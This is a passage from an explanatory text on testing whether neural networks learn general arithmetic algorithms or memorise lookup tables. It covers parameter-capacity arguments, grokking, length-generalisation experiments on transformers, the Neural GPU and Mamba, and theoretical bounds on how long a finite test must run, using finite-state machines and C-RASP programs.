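A lookup table can also get some hidden cells right if it ignores the order of the two numbers. Since 60 + 50 equals 50 + 60, a random half of the addition table contains the mirror images of about half the hidden cells. A network that stored that half and ignored order would get about 50% of the hidden cells right. A tester can prevent this by hiding each cell together with its mirror image, or by choosing an operation such as division, where the order matters.

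A tester can also check all 9,409 inputs. Kripke's puzzle then doesn't arise, because no inputs are left untried. But the network has symbols for only 97 numbers, so even a perfect score doesn't show that it has a method for any other size. How it gets the answers is a separate question, which researchers later addressed by finding a circuit for modular addition inside such networks.

### Having room for a table and using one

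Morris and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary text, and found that they memorised until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise. This suggests that a network with room for a table will memorise the table before it generalises. Song and Ye found that this isn't always true. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table for each of ten primes from 97 to 139, and on random tables of the same size, which a network can only memorise.

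The smallest networks failed on both the training and hidden cells. Somewhat larger ones learned both at about the same time, including some with more than enough capacity to store the training cells. Only the largest networks memorised the training cells first and generalised later.

Song and Ye explain this by speed. The time a network needed to memorise a random table depended mainly on f, the share of its capacity that the table took up:

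passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

A table that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. A large network memorises quickly, before it learns the rule, while a smaller one can learn the rule before it has finished memorising. Grokking began at network sizes close to where memorising and learning the rule took equally long, though typically about a third smaller. Song and Ye fitted a formula to these results, and it predicted that above a prime of about 168, no network size would show grokking in every run. They still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the formula had the trend right but not the exact boundary.

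Counting parameters could rule out a lookup table without hiding any cells, but the result depends on an estimate of how many bits each parameter can store. For several primes, the smallest networks that got nearly everything right had slightly too few parameters to store even the training cells at 0.785 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the same networks could store the training cells about four times over. The scores on the hidden cells are much better evidence because they don't depend on that estimate.

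A network can also memorise and learn a rule at the same time. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) tests transformers on a method for comparing DNA sequences. The network receives two five-letter strings and writes out a 6 × 6 grid of scores, in which each inner score follows from three of its neighbours. There are about a million possible inputs, so a full table needs at most 21 million bits. The paper's six-layer network has roughly ten million parameters and could hold that table at 3.6 bits per parameter.

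To see how much the network was memorising, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each training answer. No rule predicts these bits, so the network could learn them only by memorising each example. With few training examples, it learned the grids and the random bits at a similar pace and did badly on new inputs. With more examples, it got the whole grid right before the four bits, although the grid is much longer. This is hard to explain if the network was memorising the grids as well. Early in training, accuracy on the training grids was roughly the sum of accuracy on new grids and accuracy on the random bits, as if some grids came from the rule and others from memory. So and colleagues treat this as a rough guide, because predicting the random bits is a different task from predicting the grids.

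The networks were also trained on different amounts of data, from 200 to 100,000 examples. They needed the fewest training steps to reach 98% accuracy on new inputs when given an intermediate amount, and more examples slowed them down. In three-digit multiplication, adding data sped up learning up to a point and then made little difference.

To find out why more data can slow learning, So and colleagues used a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, that changes eight times by a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. On average, knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict the result. But in a small random sample, chance imbalances create slight correlations between single neighbours and the result, which fade as the sample grows. When So and colleagues strengthened these correlations by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones, the networks learned to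 handle ordinary rows in far fewer steps. They have not measured such correlations in the DNA task, so the explanation is still a conjecture there.

### Where counting breaks down

The counting test rules out one big table with an entry for every input, but a network can pass it easily and still have no general method. Most GCDs of random pairs are very small, so they need only about 2.4 bits each on average. A full table for Charton's 10¹² pairs would still take 2.4 trillion bits. One of his base-30 networks had room for only about a million bits, yet it scored 93.3% using just its short list of divisors.

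Addition allows a similar mixture. The shortcut described in the previous section works out each digit from its own column and the three columns to the right, and gets 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right. A network could store this shortcut as a table. Four columns contain eight digits, so the table would have 10⁸ entries of 3.3 bits each, which would fit in 92 million parameters. The billion-parameter Llama model has room for ten such tables. Researchers who have looked inside language models call a mixture of partial rules like this a "bag of heuristics".

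The column method for addition also relies on a table. In each column, a person combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Each case has one of 20 results, from 0 to 19, so the table takes about 860 bits, or 240 parameters at 3.6 bits each. The method works for numbers of any length because the person uses the same 200 entries in every column and passes the carry along. A network that contains a table may therefore still have learned an algorithm. It matters whether the network applies the table repeatedly and passes on everything that later steps need.

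A small table can still be hard to learn. Each rule that So and colleagues used to update a row of cells is a table with only eight entries, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbours. Their networks learned Rule 110 quickly, but they rarely learned to apply Rule 150 to new rows within 50,000 steps. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1.

Counting parameters instead of bits can also understate how much a network can store. The 9,409 answers for addition modulo 97, written as two-digit numbers one after another behind a decimal point, form a single number with 18,818 decimal places. A network with that number as a weight would hold the whole table in one parameter. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) avoids this problem by multiplying the number of parameters by the bits needed to store each one. The problem matters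 little in trained networks. When Morris and colleagues doubled the memory per weight from 16 to 32 bits, the measured capacity rose by only 0.3 bits per parameter.

Networks with hand-set weights can rely much more on numerical precision. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-built adder that holds an entire sum in one of its intermediate numbers. This takes at least 11 decimal digits, and 32-bit numbers keep only about seven, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. It has 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counts, but 36 if weights that copy a value unchanged are excluded.

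### Block's machine and Aaronson's argument

Philosophers discussed lookup tables long before anyone applied the idea to trained networks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used one to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

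Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who write down every one in which the machine's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It does the same after each later sentence, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

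Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processes that produce it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

Block's argument applies to arithmetic as long as the inputs have a maximum size. A complete table of 10-digit sums gives the same answers as the column method on all 10²⁰ pairs, but few people would say that it calculates them. Block adds that programmers could build a lookup-table machine for a Turing test of any given length, though a longer test would need a larger table.

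The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) focuses on this growth in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He is responding less to Block than to the claim, which he associates with the physicist Roger Penrose, that no computer could do what a human mind does. He points out that a finite table could in principle pass any Turing test of limited length. Anyone who says that computers can't pass must therefore argue that they would need too much time or memory.

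A lookup table that stores a reply for every possible conversation with a judge grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a program may need far less space. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, there would be more than 10¹²² different conversations after 41 turns. Aaronson cites roughly 10¹²² as a limit on the number of bits involved in any observable process.

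For adding long numbers, the column method is certainly far more compact than a lookup table. A table for adding two n-digit numbers needs 100ⁿ entries, while the column method needs 200 whatever n is. For conversation, Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that every program would have to be exponentially inefficient, but he also sees little hope of proving the matter either way.

Aaronson also discusses a reply that several writers have made to a related argument by the philosopher John Searle. They agree that a giant lookup table would understand nothing, but point out that it could never exist. They argue that a compact program that produced the same conversations would be different, because we could explain its small size only by supposing that it contains concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to say whether compactness determines if something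 has a mind.

The counting test supports the first half of that response. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't be Block's machine. The second half is weaker because, although a small network must use some regularity in the task to answer a huge number of inputs correctly, that regularity can be as limited as Charton's list of divisors.

Aaronson's argument is also about how the resources a method needs grow with the size of the input. Testing at a single size can't measure that growth. For example, a full table of 10-digit sums gives the same answers as the column method until the numbers reach 11 digits, where the table has no entries.

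## Testing on inputs longer than any in training

A network can't have stored the answer to a sum longer than any it trained on. If it gets such sums right, it must have learned something that applies beyond its examples. Researchers call this length generalisation and often use it to test whether a network has learned an algorithm.

### How the test works

The tester trains the network on numbers up to a fixed maximum length, say 20 digits, then measures exact-match accuracy on a separate test set for each of many greater lengths, such as 21, 25, 40, 100 and 1,000 digits. The tester repeats the experiment with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the computer's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, and then plots accuracy against length with one curve per seed.

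The mix of training lengths matters. Drawing numbers uniformly would produce hardly any short ones, as in Charton's GCD experiments. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) avoided this in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* by choosing a length first and then a random number of that length.

The score on longer inputs also depends on when training stops. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training lengths always reached 100%, but accuracy on longer numbers began to fall after a number of steps that varied greatly between runs. A tester who stops training when the score on long numbers is highest has used those numbers to choose the network, and needs new long numbers for the final score.

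The shape of the curve is informative too. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, write the probability that a network gets all n steps of a calculation right as a product:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here hₖ is the probability of a mistake at step k if all earlier steps were right. If a network applies the same rule at every step and hₖ is a constant h, it gets all n steps right with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. A network like this that scores 99% on 20-digit sums should score about 95% on 100-digit sums and 60% on 1,000-digit sums. Its accuracy falls smoothly as the inputs get longer, with no sudden drop at the training length.

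The accuracy of the Llama model in the first section collapsed just past its training length instead. Its probability of a mistake must have jumped there, which suggests that it learned a rule that works only at the positions it was trained on.

The design of transformers makes this kind of failure likely. Attention by itself ignores the order of symbols, so designers usually add a position code, a set of numbers that marks each symbol's place. In the simplest scheme, each place has its own trainable code. If training inputs have at most 20 places, the code for place 21 keeps its random starting values. The network may have learned a correct rule for carrying, but at place 21 that rule receives meaningless input.

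### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) describes the Neural GPU, one of the first networks to do well on this test. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it to add and multiply binary numbers. It places the input in a grid and repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours, using the same weights for every cell. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so longer numbers get more steps.

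Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers of up to 20 bits (binary digits), written with the lowest bit first. They started with short numbers and moved on to longer ones as it mastered them. They compared it with two recurrent networks, which read an input one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One could also store symbols on a stack, and the other was an LSTM, a standard design, with attention added.

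| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

All three networks add 20-bit numbers perfectly, and their results differ only on the longer tests. But each result comes from a search over 729 training runs. Many of the Neural GPU runs produced networks that worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few runs produced a network that made no errors at 2,000 bits.

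Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, then looked for inputs on which the successful networks fail. Their adders got more than 99% of random sums right on numbers much longer than those in training, even when one wrong digit in 100 counted as a failure. But most of the decimal adders became unreliable when a carry had to run through more than six digits, which rarely happens in random sums.

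The shortcut described earlier, which looks at only a few columns to the right of each digit, would explain both results, because it works equally well on numbers of any length.

Price and colleagues also tried including sums with long carries in the training set. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could span more than 20. The networks then usually got carries of 20 digits right, but not carries of 30, even though they had passed a test with longer numbers.

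Networks trained to multiply also failed on some small numbers padded with zeros. A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit products could answer 2 × 2 correctly but get it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when the digits were padded. Networks trained with different seeds failed on different padded products, so averaging their outputs removed the problem. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

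### Number formats and position codes

Nogueira and colleagues trained T5, a transformer already trained on ordinary text, to add numbers. They put a label after each digit to mark its column, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". With these labels, the model learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits almost perfectly if training covered the same lengths. But when it trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, it got no 20-digit sums right, whether it had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

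Training on longer numbers helped some of the models. The next table gives the accuracy on 60-digit sums for models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits.

| Parameters | Answer starts with the highest digit | Answer starts with the lowest digit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 220 million | 86.2% | 0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

Two of the models did far worse when they wrote the answer starting with the lowest digit, though this order ought to be easier because each step needs only two digits and one carry. In 52 + 148 = 200, the first digit of the answer depends on carries from both columns to its right, so a model that writes it first has to work out the whole sum beforehand. Nogueira and colleagues suspected that the usual order helps because the first label, such as 10e60, fixes the length of the answer.

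They also examined the wrong answers. A 770-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits wrote the labels of a 60-digit sum correctly from 10e60 to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27 and continued correctly to the end, leaving out ten digits in the middle. Models with other sizes and training lengths skipped digits in the same way. Exact-match accuracy counts this as a failed addition, although the fault is in keeping track of the columns and may have nothing to do with carrying. This model's accuracy on 60-digit sums stayed between 20% and 50% even when its training set was increased from 100,000 examples to 10 million.

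Later work therefore concentrated on helping the network find matching digits. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) changed the position codes or the way the numbers were written. With 120,000 training examples, its transformers could extend addition from 10 digits to 12, while transformers trained the usual way could not go beyond 10.

In 2024, McLeish and colleagues went much further in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They wrote numbers with the lowest digit first and gave each digit a code for its place in the number, so that digits in the same column had the same code. In training, the codes started from a random value instead of 1, so the network was trained on codes above 20 even though no number had more than 20 digits. The trained transformers reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

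These codes remove an obstacle, but they also supply part of the column method, because they line up the digits as a person does by writing one number under the other. So the result is better evidence that a transformer can learn to carry than that it can find the whole method by itself. Lining up digits also doesn't help with every task. Price and colleagues found that it made addition easier for the Neural GPU but multiplication harder.

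In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee and colleagues changed the training data instead. They had a model answer problems slightly harder than those in its training, retrained it on its own answers, and repeated this many times. On addition problems, the model progressed from 10-digit numbers to 100-digit ones. By then, its training data included 100-digit sums, although nobody had supplied the right answers to them. Each round still relied on some length generalisation, because the model's answers at the next length had to be mostly right to be useful for training.

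### Results that depend on the seed

Networks with the same design, the same kind of training data and perfect scores on the training lengths can still behave very differently on longer inputs. Price and colleagues measured this by training a decimal adder with 1,121 seeds. For each network, they recorded how long a carry had to be before the network got more than half of the sums wrong.

- For 94% of the networks, the limit was between 7 and 9 digits.
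- About 5.5% coped with carries of at least 33 digits, and 1% with at least 52.
- The best network reached 112 digits.

Hardly any network fell between the two groups, so an average over all of them would describe almost none of them. Small samples would also mislead, because training five networks would give only about a 25% chance of finding one from the better group. A 95% chance would require 53 runs. Price and colleagues estimated by rough extrapolation that finding an adder that could handle carries of 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs.

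Transformers' accuracy on longer inputs also varies between training runs. When Nogueira and colleagues changed only the seed that generated the training data, accuracy on longer numbers changed by 20 to 40 percentage points. In a 2024 paper, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou and colleagues used a good combination of number format and position codes to get transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. But the results differed widely with the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

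Many experiments include too few training runs to measure how often training succeeds. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) describes a network that learned to multiply 5-digit decimal numbers and was then tested on 50-digit ones. Two of five training runs produced a network with less than 1% error. This shows that the design can learn to multiply numbers longer than those in training, but with only five runs, the long-run share of successes could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

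The training examples fit many rules, which is Kripke's problem in practice, and chance events in training influence which rule a network learns. One successful run is enough to show that a kind of network can learn a general rule, but estimating how often it does so takes many runs.

### Recurrent networks and memory

The length of input a network can handle also depends on its memory. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Networks without an added memory, such as a stack or a tape, mostly failed on tasks where the amount to remember grew with the input's length.

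Other tasks need only a small, fixed memory. In streaming parity, a network reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A machine with two states can do this for a sequence of any length by switching state at each 1 and staying in the same state at each 0.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 units on this task. The training set contained every sequence of up to 10 symbols, about 2,000 in all, and the network went on to work on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. By following its internal states during training, they found that it learned in two phases.

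In the first phase, the network gave each sequence its own state. The states formed a tree, with two new branches for every symbol added. The tree is much like a lookup table, and it can't handle longer sequences because it ends at the longest training sequence.

The second phase began when the training error reached zero. States started to merge if they required the same answers for any further input. For example, 101 and 000 both contain an even number of 1s, so the right answers are the same for both, whatever symbols follow. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged met this condition. Eventually, every new symbol led to an existing state, and the network began to work at all tested lengths at the same time. It still had more than two states, but when van Rossem and Saxe combined the redundant ones, they got exactly the two-state machine for parity.

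They attribute the merging to how training changes a network. If two states lie close together and one already gives the right answers, moving the other towards it is often the quickest way to reduce the error. In their analysis, states merge only with enough training data and small enough starting weights, and their experimental results were consistent with this. Outside those conditions, the network still got every training sequence right, but it was 50% accurate on sequences of 100 symbols, no better than guessing.

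This is stronger evidence than a high score on long sequences, because it includes a reason why length shouldn't matter. That reason doesn't apply to every task. As Kaiser and Sutskever point out, a machine with a fixed number of states can add if it receives the matching digits of both numbers together, starting with the lowest, because it only has to remember the carry. But a machine of this kind can't do long multiplication.

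### External tools and local rules

A network with a fixed memory can handle more tasks if it can also use external memory. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Infinity and Beyond* with Mamba, a state space model (a modern relative of the recurrent network). They gave Mamba a tool that moves a pointer along the text and reads the symbol there, and trained it to use this tool to reproduce every step of the column method.

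After training on numbers of up to 5 digits, Mamba, using a tool and written steps, got 1,000-digit sums completely right. An answer counted only if the written steps were right too. Two transformers trained in the same way failed on longer sums. When Malach and colleagues removed the tool or the written steps, there was little or no length generalisation.

The results on other tasks were mixed. Mamba also learned to multiply a 1,000-digit number by a one- or two-digit number after training on numbers of up to 10 digits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between three rods, it generalized only from 8 discs to 12, with 49% accuracy for the best of ten seeds. But the length of the solution grows much faster than the number of discs: 8 discs take at least 255 moves, and 12 take at least 4,095.

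Every training example spelled out the column method, so Mamba did not have to discover it. It learned to carry out each small step so reliably that it got thousands in a row right.

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) takes a similar approach without a separate tool. The network is a row of cells that all follow the same learned rule, and each cell takes input only from its neighbours. After every step, the network rounds each cell to the nearest allowed symbol so that small errors don't build up. The adder, which has 99 parameters, trained on 16-bit numbers and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to a million bits.

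Wei included the case on which the Neural GPU failed, a sum such as 1111 + 1 in which the carry runs through the whole number. With a million bits, the network took 1,000,001 steps for this sum and only 22 for a random one. But training showed the network the correct next symbol for each local step, so it learned only a very small rule, and its design supplied the rest of the algorithm. Because such a rule depends only on a few neighbouring cells, it has a limited number of cases, and checking all of them would be better evidence than testing a handful of million-bit sums.

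### Loops that wear out

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before writing each symbol. A looped transformer removes this limit by passing its input through the same layers repeatedly. Liang and colleagues studied two looped designs on chains of relations. The network receives a starting item and a list of relations, and must follow the relations in sequence to reach the final item. Training inputs had at most 12 symbols, consisting of a starting item and 11 relations.

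Both designs worked somewhat beyond that length and then got worse. In one, the network keeps the current item in one fixed place and updates it at each loop. On inputs with 30 symbols, it got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Liang and colleagues then replaced its record of the current item with the one from a matching 20-symbol input, and accuracy on the same steps rose to 83.6%. So the network could still apply the relations, but its record of the current item had deteriorated. It also hardly ever recovered from an error, so one wrong step usually made the rest of the chain wrong.

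These networks had learned a repeatable step but still failed on long inputs, so a failure past the training length doesn't always mean that the network's rule depends on position.

### Longer is not always harder

Liang and colleagues also found right answers on longer inputs that did not require the whole calculation. In one of their tasks, the network starts with a number s, and at each step it multiplies the current number by the next input x, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number M. Suppose M is 50 and the next two inputs are 10 and 5. The calculation gives:

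5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6

The remainder after division by 50 is 6, whatever s was, so these two steps have erased the effect of everything before them. If the inputs are drawn evenly from 0 to 49, the last 20 determine the answer about 94% of the time. A network that ignored the beginning of a 1,000-step calculation could therefore still get most answers right.

This is much harder when M is prime, because then only a multiplication by 0 erases the earlier steps. One of the looped designs succeeded on longer inputs for every non-prime M tested, but for only one of the three primes, 11. With M = 50, its final answers were right, but the early intermediate results were hard to find inside the network. Before using length as a test, testers should check that the answer depends on the whole input.

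### Other ways to leave the training distribution

Test inputs can differ from the training data in ways other than length, and mazes are a good example. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 9 × 9 mazes. When the networks ran for more steps, they could solve much larger mazes, including 59 × 59 mazes. This looks like strong evidence that they learned a general method of solving mazes.

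In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson and colleagues changed properties of the mazes besides size. The training mazes had no loops, so there was only one route between any two points. Networks that had handled larger mazes failed in several ways when these other properties changed, for instance when the test mazes contained loops.

A method can work on mazes of every size and still fail on mazes with loops. In a maze without loops, a solver can keep blocking off dead ends until only the route is left. A loop has no dead end, so this method leaves both ways around it open. The method is a real algorithm, but only for solving mazes without loops.

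For addition, the tester can vary at least these properties separately:

- the number of digits
- the length of the longest carry
- the difference in length between the two numbers
- the number of zeros in front

The Neural GPU's results show why they need separate tests, since it did well with more digits and badly with longer carries.

### How to read a pass or a failure

If a network fails on longer inputs, it doesn't compute the right function on them in the format it received, which is all a user needs to know. But the network may still have a rule for carrying, or another network of the same kind may be able to learn one. For example, the Neural GPU did not learn long decimal multiplication in Kaiser and Sutskever's experiments. Price and colleagues later succeeded by training large networks first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10, and the improved Neural GPU from 2017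 succeeded with each decimal digit written as four bits.

Several checks can help find the cause of a failure. The tester can retrain the network with a different number format or different position codes. Column labels, for example, helped the Qwen model in the first section with longer numbers. The tester can also try an easier task at the same length. If a network can't even copy a 20-digit number, its failure on 20-digit sums is weak evidence that it hasn't learned to carry. The wrong answers may also show what happened, as the ten missing digits did for T5.

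A pass rules out a table of whole answers and a rule that works only at the trained positions. It counts for more if the test includes structured inputs such as long carries, if the network passes with most random seeds, and if the designers supplied little of the method. Mamba's 1,000-digit sums are a good result for reliability, but they are weak evidence about whether a network could discover the column method.

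Every such test also has a longest input. Malach and colleagues did not measure accuracy beyond 1,000 digits, and technical limits kept Kaiser and Sutskever from testing much above 2,000 bits. Any claim about longer numbers needs an argument as well as a test score.

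## What a finite test can prove about all lengths

A network may answer every input up to some length correctly and still follow a rule like quus, which goes wrong on longer ones. A finite test can exclude this only if the tester knows something about the kind of rule the network follows. If two rules of a simple enough kind differ anywhere, they differ on some short input, so agreement on all short inputs proves agreement at every length.

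### Machines with a fixed number of states

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state. The two-state machine for parity in the previous section is an example. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) shows that if two machines, each with at most c states, give different outputs on some input, then they do so on an input of length 2c − 2 or less.

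A standard counting argument explains this number. The two machines have at most 2c states between them. Two states belong to the same group if they give the same answer on every input up to a given length. At length 0 there are two groups, the states that answer yes and the states that answer no. Each time the length goes up by one, either some group splits or no group will ever split again. There can be at most 2c groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2c − 2 steps.

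For parity, c is 2. If a network works as a two-state machine, correct answers on seven inputs (the empty one, two of length 1 and four of length 2) are enough to prove that it computes parity at every length. For a 100-state machine, the test must reach length 198, and there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ inputs up to that length.

A tester cannot tell from a network's answers how many states it has. The network's design doesn't give a useful limit either, because a recurrent network with 100 units stored as 32-bit numbers could have up to 2³²⁰⁰ states. The tester has to look inside the network, as van Rossem and Saxe did for parity.

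### Programming languages that mirror a transformer

A transformer doesn't fit this description, because attention gives it access to the whole input. To find similar limits for transformers, researchers first needed a way to write down the rules a transformer can follow. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations in a transformer's layers.

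*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses a restricted version of RASP called RASP-L. A RASP-L program works on all positions of its input at once. It can apply the same operation to every position, or let each position collect information from earlier positions that meet a condition, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each line needs at most one layer.

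One task is counting from one number to another, for example from 2 to 5. The program finds the two numbers in the input and compares the last number written with the second input number. If they match, it stops. Otherwise it writes the next number. None of these steps depends on how long the count is.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to length-generalise if three conditions hold:

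1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. The task has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers generalised to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP-L programs, including counting, sorting and copying sequences without repeated symbols. They failed on addition, parity and copying with repeats, for which nobody had found a RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues then changed how they wrote the inputs and intermediate steps for addition and parity so that short programs existed, and the transformers generalised much better. This is stronger evidence than the original pattern because it tests the prediction that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a task has a short program.

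The conjecture still has a weakness, because a programmer's failure to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large transformer with random starting weights may mix many calculations chaotically. Zhou and colleagues offer RASP-L as a way to predict results and don't claim that trained weights resemble the program.

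### Balanced brackets in six lines

C-RASP, short for counting RASP, is defined precisely enough for mathematical proofs. Its basic instruction counts the positions so far at which some condition holds. A program can add and subtract these counts, compare the result with a fixed number, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The program's answer is the value of its last line at the end of the input.

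Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that checks whether brackets balance and never nest more than four deep. In words, its lines are:

1. Opening brackets minus closing brackets is at least 0.
2. Opening brackets minus closing brackets is at most 4.
3. Lines 1 and 2 both hold.
4. Line 3 holds here and at every earlier position.
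5. The numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.
6. Lines 4 and 5 both hold.

For `(()())`, the difference is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. It stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0, so the program accepts the input. For `())(`, the difference is 1, 0, −1, 0. The program rejects this input because line 1 fails at the third bracket, even though line 5 holds at the end. Five opening brackets in a row violate line 2.

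This program has depth two because line 4 in effect counts the positions where line 3 failed, and line 3 depends on counts. Each level of counting corresponds to one layer of a transformer. Attention can count by averaging. If an opening bracket has the value 1 and a closing bracket −1, the sign of the average shows which kind has been more common so far.

In 2025, Huang, Yang and colleagues used C-RASP to prove a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each training length, this learner chooses a transformer with limited numerical precision that gets every training input right, favouring simpler transformers. Within the transformer, the effect of position may depend only on the distance between two symbols and must vanish beyond some distance. If a task has a C-RASP program, then once the training length is large enough, the chosen transformer also works on longer inputs.

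The theorem doesn't give that length. It builds on a 1967 result by Mark Gold that has the same limitation. Gold's learner goes through a list of all rules of a given kind and always picks the first that fits the examples seen so far. Every wrong rule ahead of the right one eventually fails, so the learner reaches the right rule and stays there, but there is no way to tell when this has happened. Chen and colleagues point out that Gold's guarantee even covers many tasks on which transformers fail to length-generalise in practice.

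### How far a test must go

Chen and colleagues define the missing quantity as length complexity. It depends on the size c of the rules under consideration, such as the number of states in a machine or symbols in a program:

f(c) = the largest value, over all pairs of different rules of size at most c, of the length of the shortest input on which the two differ

Suppose the network's rule and the correct rule both have size at most c. If the network answers every input up to length f(c) correctly, it is correct at every length. For finite-state machines, f(c) is at most 2c − 2.

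For C-RASP programs of depth one, Chen and colleagues find that a length proportional to T² is enough, where T is the largest number in the program. They also find a sufficient length for some programs of depth two. However, these programs can't contain comparisons with a fixed number, such as "at most 4", and Yang and colleagues prove that they can't express the bracket task.

Yang and colleagues then show that for C-RASP in general, once programs have depth two, no algorithm can take c as input and always return a number at least as large as f(c). Each f(c) is still finite, because there are only finitely many pairs of programs to compare for a given c.

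The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, such as 3x² + 1 = y³. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no computer program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program in three steps.

First, they break the equation into small ones of the forms x = 5, x + y = z and x · y = z. Next, they write possible solutions as strings, where the number of times a letter occurs is the value of that variable. The string for 3 · 2 = 6 is:

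xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

The string contains three x's, two y's and six lower-case z's. The capital letters are spacers. At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y it checks that there have been equal numbers of z's and Z's. This forces each block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so a program that can only add and subtract counts can check a multiplication.

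Finally, they join the strings for all the small equations and require each variable to have the same value throughout. The finished program accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and none if it doesn't.

This program differs from one that always answers no only if the equation has a solution. If a computer could calculate a safe test length, it could run the program on every string up to that length and find out whether there is a solution. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

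The right rule in this comparison is very simple. The difficulty comes from rival rules that also answer no until the input is extremely long. A learner that always chose the smallest program fitting its examples would never choose a rival larger than the right rule. Nobody has shown that training works this way, so a tester has to allow for any rival the network could express.

In the bracket task, how much testing is needed depends on which rival programs the network might be running. A finite-state machine can do the task with six states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to 4 and one for inputs that have already failed. If we know the network is equivalent to a machine with at most six states, passing all 2,047 inputs of up to ten brackets proves it correct at every length. If we know only that it follows some C-RASP program of depth two, there is no general formula for the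 length at which we can stop testing.

### Bounds for limited precision

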